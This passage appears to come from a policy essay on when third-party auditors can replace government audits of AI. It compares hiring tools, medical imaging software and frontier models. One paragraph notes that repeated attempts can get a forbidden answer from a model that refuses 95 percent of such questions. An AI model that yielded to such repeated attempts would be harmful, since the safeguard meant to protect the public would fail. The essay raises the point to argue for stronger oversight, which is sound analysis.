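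For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark therefore suggest judging the private regulators' methods. Developers would have to hire a licensed company to attack their models and look for dangerous weaknesses. A government-appointed expert group would decide whether each company's work justified "high confidence" that attackers couldn't use the model to help make certain toxins. But the reason for delegating was that governments lacked expertise, and the group would need much of that same expertise. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit technical experts.

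Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge that a regulatory market needs enough customers. If only two or three companies develop a type of AI, several private regulators can't earn enough to stay in business, and the threat of losing a license becomes less believable. This is a serious problem for frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark present regulatory markets as an addition to existing methods and say they won't suit every case.

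### Letting the risk decide

Stein and colleagues compare nine auditing regimes and derive a three-step test from them. A government first asks how critical the audit is, given the possible harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risks, the cost of verification and the sensitivity of the information. A public body, or an auditor it appoints, should carry out critical audits. Companies should choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardized.

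The next step is to ask who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. Private firms are a better fit when there are many audits to do, unless the auditors would need sensitive information. The last step is to match the auditor to these needs. In nuclear plant cybersecurity, for example, a failure could be catastrophic, information is restricted and there are few operators. In the American system, public bodies judge the evidence and help collect it.

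For advanced AI, the test gives different answers for different parts of an audit.

| What the auditor examines | Who should do it, according to Stein and colleagues |
|---|---|
| How the company manages risk | Private auditors under public oversight |
| Most security against theft and intrusion | Private auditors under public oversight |
| Standard tests of a model's answers | Private auditors under public oversight |
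| Critical dangers, using access to the model's inner workings | A public body, with experts it appoints |

Public bodies might run the most sensitive tests in teams that include appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. The developer's staff would help officials understand an unfamiliar model, but the officials would still need to decide which tests the team ran.

The test's result depends heavily on how dangerous AI is, so people who disagree about the risk can reach opposite conclusions. Stein and colleagues score each industry from 1 to 3 on factors such as possible harm, uncertainty and market concentration. Nuclear cybersecurity averages 2.66, aviation 2.43 and radio devices 1.43. Advanced AI could average anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, so it might need less public involvement than military contractors' cybersecurity (1.86) or more than nuclear cybersecurity.

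Some of the measures are also crude. For example, Stein and colleagues gauge public concern by counting Google News results. The evidence from hospitals, ships and Gujarat is a better guide to how well particular arrangements work, but it covers fewer of them.

The comparison also suggests that the right choice between direct and third-party audit can change as regulators learn more. In healthcare, aviation and several other industries, public bodies used what they learned from years of access to companies' information to write more standardized guidelines. Private auditors then took over some of the auditing. On this view, one purpose of direct audit is to teach the regulator enough to delegate safely.

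### What developers and their critics want

Anthropic's chief executive wants qualified outsiders to test frontier models in a system modeled on aviation. The company's Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) adds details that would limit a developer's control over its evaluators. A government agency could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Evaluators could publish their disagreements with the developer, and following the rules would not protect a developer from lawsuits.

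Anthropic also considers replacement in the other direction. It suggests that the government build its own testing capacity, which could eventually "supplement or even substitute for" independent evaluators. More recently, Anthropic said it supports both independent evaluation and government testing.

However, one of its options for restraining the agency would make the government depend heavily on outside audits. The agency could not act on its own assessment of a model's risk. It could act only if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, or if the process was faulty, such as when the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access. If a qualified evaluator with good access wrongly cleared a model, the agency might have no grounds to stop it. That would be a bigger transfer of power than the FAA made to Boeing, because the FAA could still ground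 an airplane on its own judgment. Anthropic has an interest in limiting the government's discretion over its products, though arbitrary bans are a legitimate concern.

Other developers also favor outside testing. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act and that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing an industry standards body like the one Demis Hassabis suggested. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposal for a federal law because it explains in much more detail how federal rules would override state laws than how anyone would measure risk or set up the assessors. A single national law would benefit OpenAI even if nobody built the auditing system.

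Civil-society groups are divided. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* supports outside audits of frontier models and compares the auditors to financial accounting firms. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people. Anthropic's framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, so it wouldn't help someone rejected by a biased hiring tool.

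A narrow scope helps because auditors can do a few difficult tests better than they can do many. It becomes a problem if lawmakers treat a certificate for catastrophic risks as a reason to do nothing about other harms. Advocacy groups have less money at stake than developers, but they too want audits to focus on the problems they campaign about.

The public may also distrust auditors for political reasons. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research. Paying auditors from a common fund wouldn't answer this criticism. A government tester would have a clearer public mandate, but its priorities might change with each administration.

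### Five conditions for replacement

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Hadfield and Clark's approach requires outcomes that a government can measure and a market with enough companies. Stein and colleagues accept company-chosen auditors where risks are well understood. The case against any replacement is strongest where a mistake could be disastrous. Together with evidence from other industries, these arguments suggest five conditions under which a regulator can stop auditing a type of product itself.

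**Measurable criteria.** Competent auditors should reach the same verdict from the same evidence, and the verdict should reflect the danger the law addresses. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for chatbots that requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions sampled from a bank of questions it should refuse. Auditors using the same questions would probably agree on whether a model passed. But if each attempt to get a forbidden answer had an independent 5 percent chance of success, a user who made 14 attempts would have a better than even chance of getting one. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the model would resist a determined person.

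A public body should also set the criterion when that involves a political choice, such as what makes a hiring decision fair, which people disagree about. Hadfield and Clark note that a private institute developed safety standards for steam boilers in the 1830s, but this worked because everybody agreed that boilers shouldn't explode.

When harm is limited and reversible, a regulator can decide whether to add a direct audit by comparing its cost with the damage it would prevent. Suppose a direct audit costs $100,000 per product, and in 2 of every 100 products it finds a serious defect that the third-party auditor missed. Each discovery then costs $5 million on average, so the direct audit is worth adding if such a defect would do more than that in damage on average. This comparison is less useful when nobody can undo the harm, since people may reasonably pay much more to prevent deaths than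 to prevent losses that money can repair.

Third-party audit works better when there are many similar systems to certify. If a good test costs $5 million to design, that is $10,000 per product for 500 products, but $1 million per product for five. A large market can also support several auditors, so the regulator can remove a bad one and still have others. It also produces enough certificates for the regulator to estimate how often each auditor is wrong by re-auditing some of them.

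Reputation and penalties restrain a careless auditor only if people find out about its mistakes. If failures are rare or hard to recognize, somebody has to search for them.

The regulator needs the access, staff and legal power to re-audit what an auditor has checked, and it has to act on what it finds. Collecting figures on the deficiencies auditors miss, as Medicare did for years, isn't enough if the auditors don't improve.

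Some conditions matter more than others. Frequent re-audits can partly make up for errors that would otherwise stay hidden. But they can't make up for a criterion that nobody can measure, because the second auditor would have no reliable result to compare with the first. Checking only a sample is also not enough where a single missed defect could be catastrophic. No study has tested the five conditions together, so they are better treated as reasons for caution than as a formula.

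| Condition | Hiring tool | Medical imaging tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable criteria | Yes, once the government defines fairness | Yes, for well-understood diseases | For procedures, but not for overall safety |
| Limited and reversible harm | Partly | Depends on the disease and the doctor's role | No |
| Many similar systems | Yes | Yes, for common types of scan | No |
| Errors that come to light | Rarely, unless someone looks | Slowly | Possibly only after a disaster |
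| Working re-audits | Feasible | Feasible with scans the company hasn't seen | Difficult and expensive |
| Can outside audit replace direct audit? | Yes for most testing, if the regulator finds missing audits | Perhaps, for familiar products | No for dangerous abilities, perhaps for some procedures |

### A hiring tool

An auditor can easily calculate how often a hiring tool recommends men and women. The government has to decide which measure of fairness applies and what difference is acceptable, and it has to require enough data. If a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio is 0.8, but at 95 percent confidence the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.1. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women recommended at the same rates, the range narrows to 0.78–0.83. Auditors of tools used by small employers would need to pool data from many employers.

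The harm from a wrong certificate is usually limited but not trivial. An employer can reconsider a rejected applicant or pay compensation, but only if someone discovers the mistake. The same tool may also reject the same person at many companies. Since the regulator can't rely on complaints, it would need to rerun some audits on the original data.

Outside auditors could therefore replace most direct testing of hiring tools if there were a public pass mark, preserved data and regular re-audits. New York City's law would not qualify, because it has no pass mark and the city had trouble finding employers that should have commissioned audits. Auditors can't do that search for the regulator, because those employers never hired them. Under the EU's AI Act, makers of hiring software will normally assess their own products, so requiring an outside audit would add a check without replacing a direct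 audit.

The verdict is less certain if the tool does more than rank applications. A system that interviews people, infers their personality and rejects them without human review would be harder to test against a simple ratio. Two auditors might agree that it treats men and women equally but disagree about whether it measures anything relevant to the job.

### A medical imaging tool

To test software that marks possible tumors on scans, an auditor can run it on scans from patients whose diagnosis is known, then count the cancers it misses and the healthy patients it flags. A second auditor can repeat the test with different scans. Many products do much the same job, so a regulator could compare auditors fairly well.

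The harm is harder to classify. If a doctor reads every scan independently, the doctor may catch the software's mistake. If the hospital uses the software to decide which scans a doctor reads at all, a tumor the software misses could go untreated until it is too late. The same product might satisfy the harm condition in only some hospitals, so the certificate has to specify how hospitals may use it.

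Mistakes also take a long time to discover. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people a year, 60 of them have cancer, and a defect reduces the share of cancers the software finds from 90 to 85 percent. The hospital would miss three more cancers a year, which its staff could easily put down to chance. Across 100 such hospitals, the defect would cause 300 more missed cancers a year. A regulator that collected results from all of them would have a good chance of noticing, while one that waited for hospitals to complain might not.

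Outside review could reasonably replace direct review for a new version of a familiar product if a doctor still reads each scan and hospitals report missed diagnoses. The US FDA doesn't let outside review replace its own. It occasionally refuses devices that outside reviewers recommended, which is a reason to keep checking a sample of their work, even for familiar products.

A regulator should directly examine a tool that detects a disease in a new way or works without a doctor. Software that keeps learning after hospitals start using it is a difficult case because, until suitable tests exist, an outside certificate could describe a version that no longer exists. Hadfield and Clark suggest that current regulators and people who work in device companies may be the most likely to devise those tests.

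### A frontier model

Frontier models fail most of the conditions for replacing direct audit. There is no accepted test of whether such a model is safe overall, the worst harms could be catastrophic and irreversible, and there are only a handful of leading developers. A dangerous ability might remain hidden until someone used it. Adding a direct test that cost $3 million would be worth the money if it reduced the chance of a $1 billion disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points. A regulator should therefore use outside audits in addition to its own tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

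The answer is less clear for other parts of the audit. An outside auditor can check whether a developer followed its written procedures, and a regulator could recheck a few of the findings instead of repeating all the work. Security is harder to delegate because a thief who copies a model can keep using it after the developer fixes the weakness. Stein and colleagues would leave most security audits to private firms because the methods are relatively mature, but the regulator should at least repeat the security tests for the most dangerous models.

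If the regulator's staff can't yet do the direct tests well, requiring the regulator's approval could delay models without making them much safer. Brundage and colleagues point to limits on government expertise. These limits are a good reason to start with outside audits but a weak one for making them permanent, since a government that never tests models won't learn how to test them.

Anthropic imagines private evaluators coming first and the government possibly replacing them later. Stein and colleagues found industries where public bodies learned first and private auditors later took over some of the work. Joint teams would allow for both possibilities, because officials could learn from outside experts while running tests whose results count. After a few years, officials could test the same models separately from the auditors and compare the results. The government would have some evidence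 for stepping back from those tests if the auditors consistently found everything the officials did, but a strong reason to keep running them if the officials kept finding dangerous abilities that the auditors had missed.
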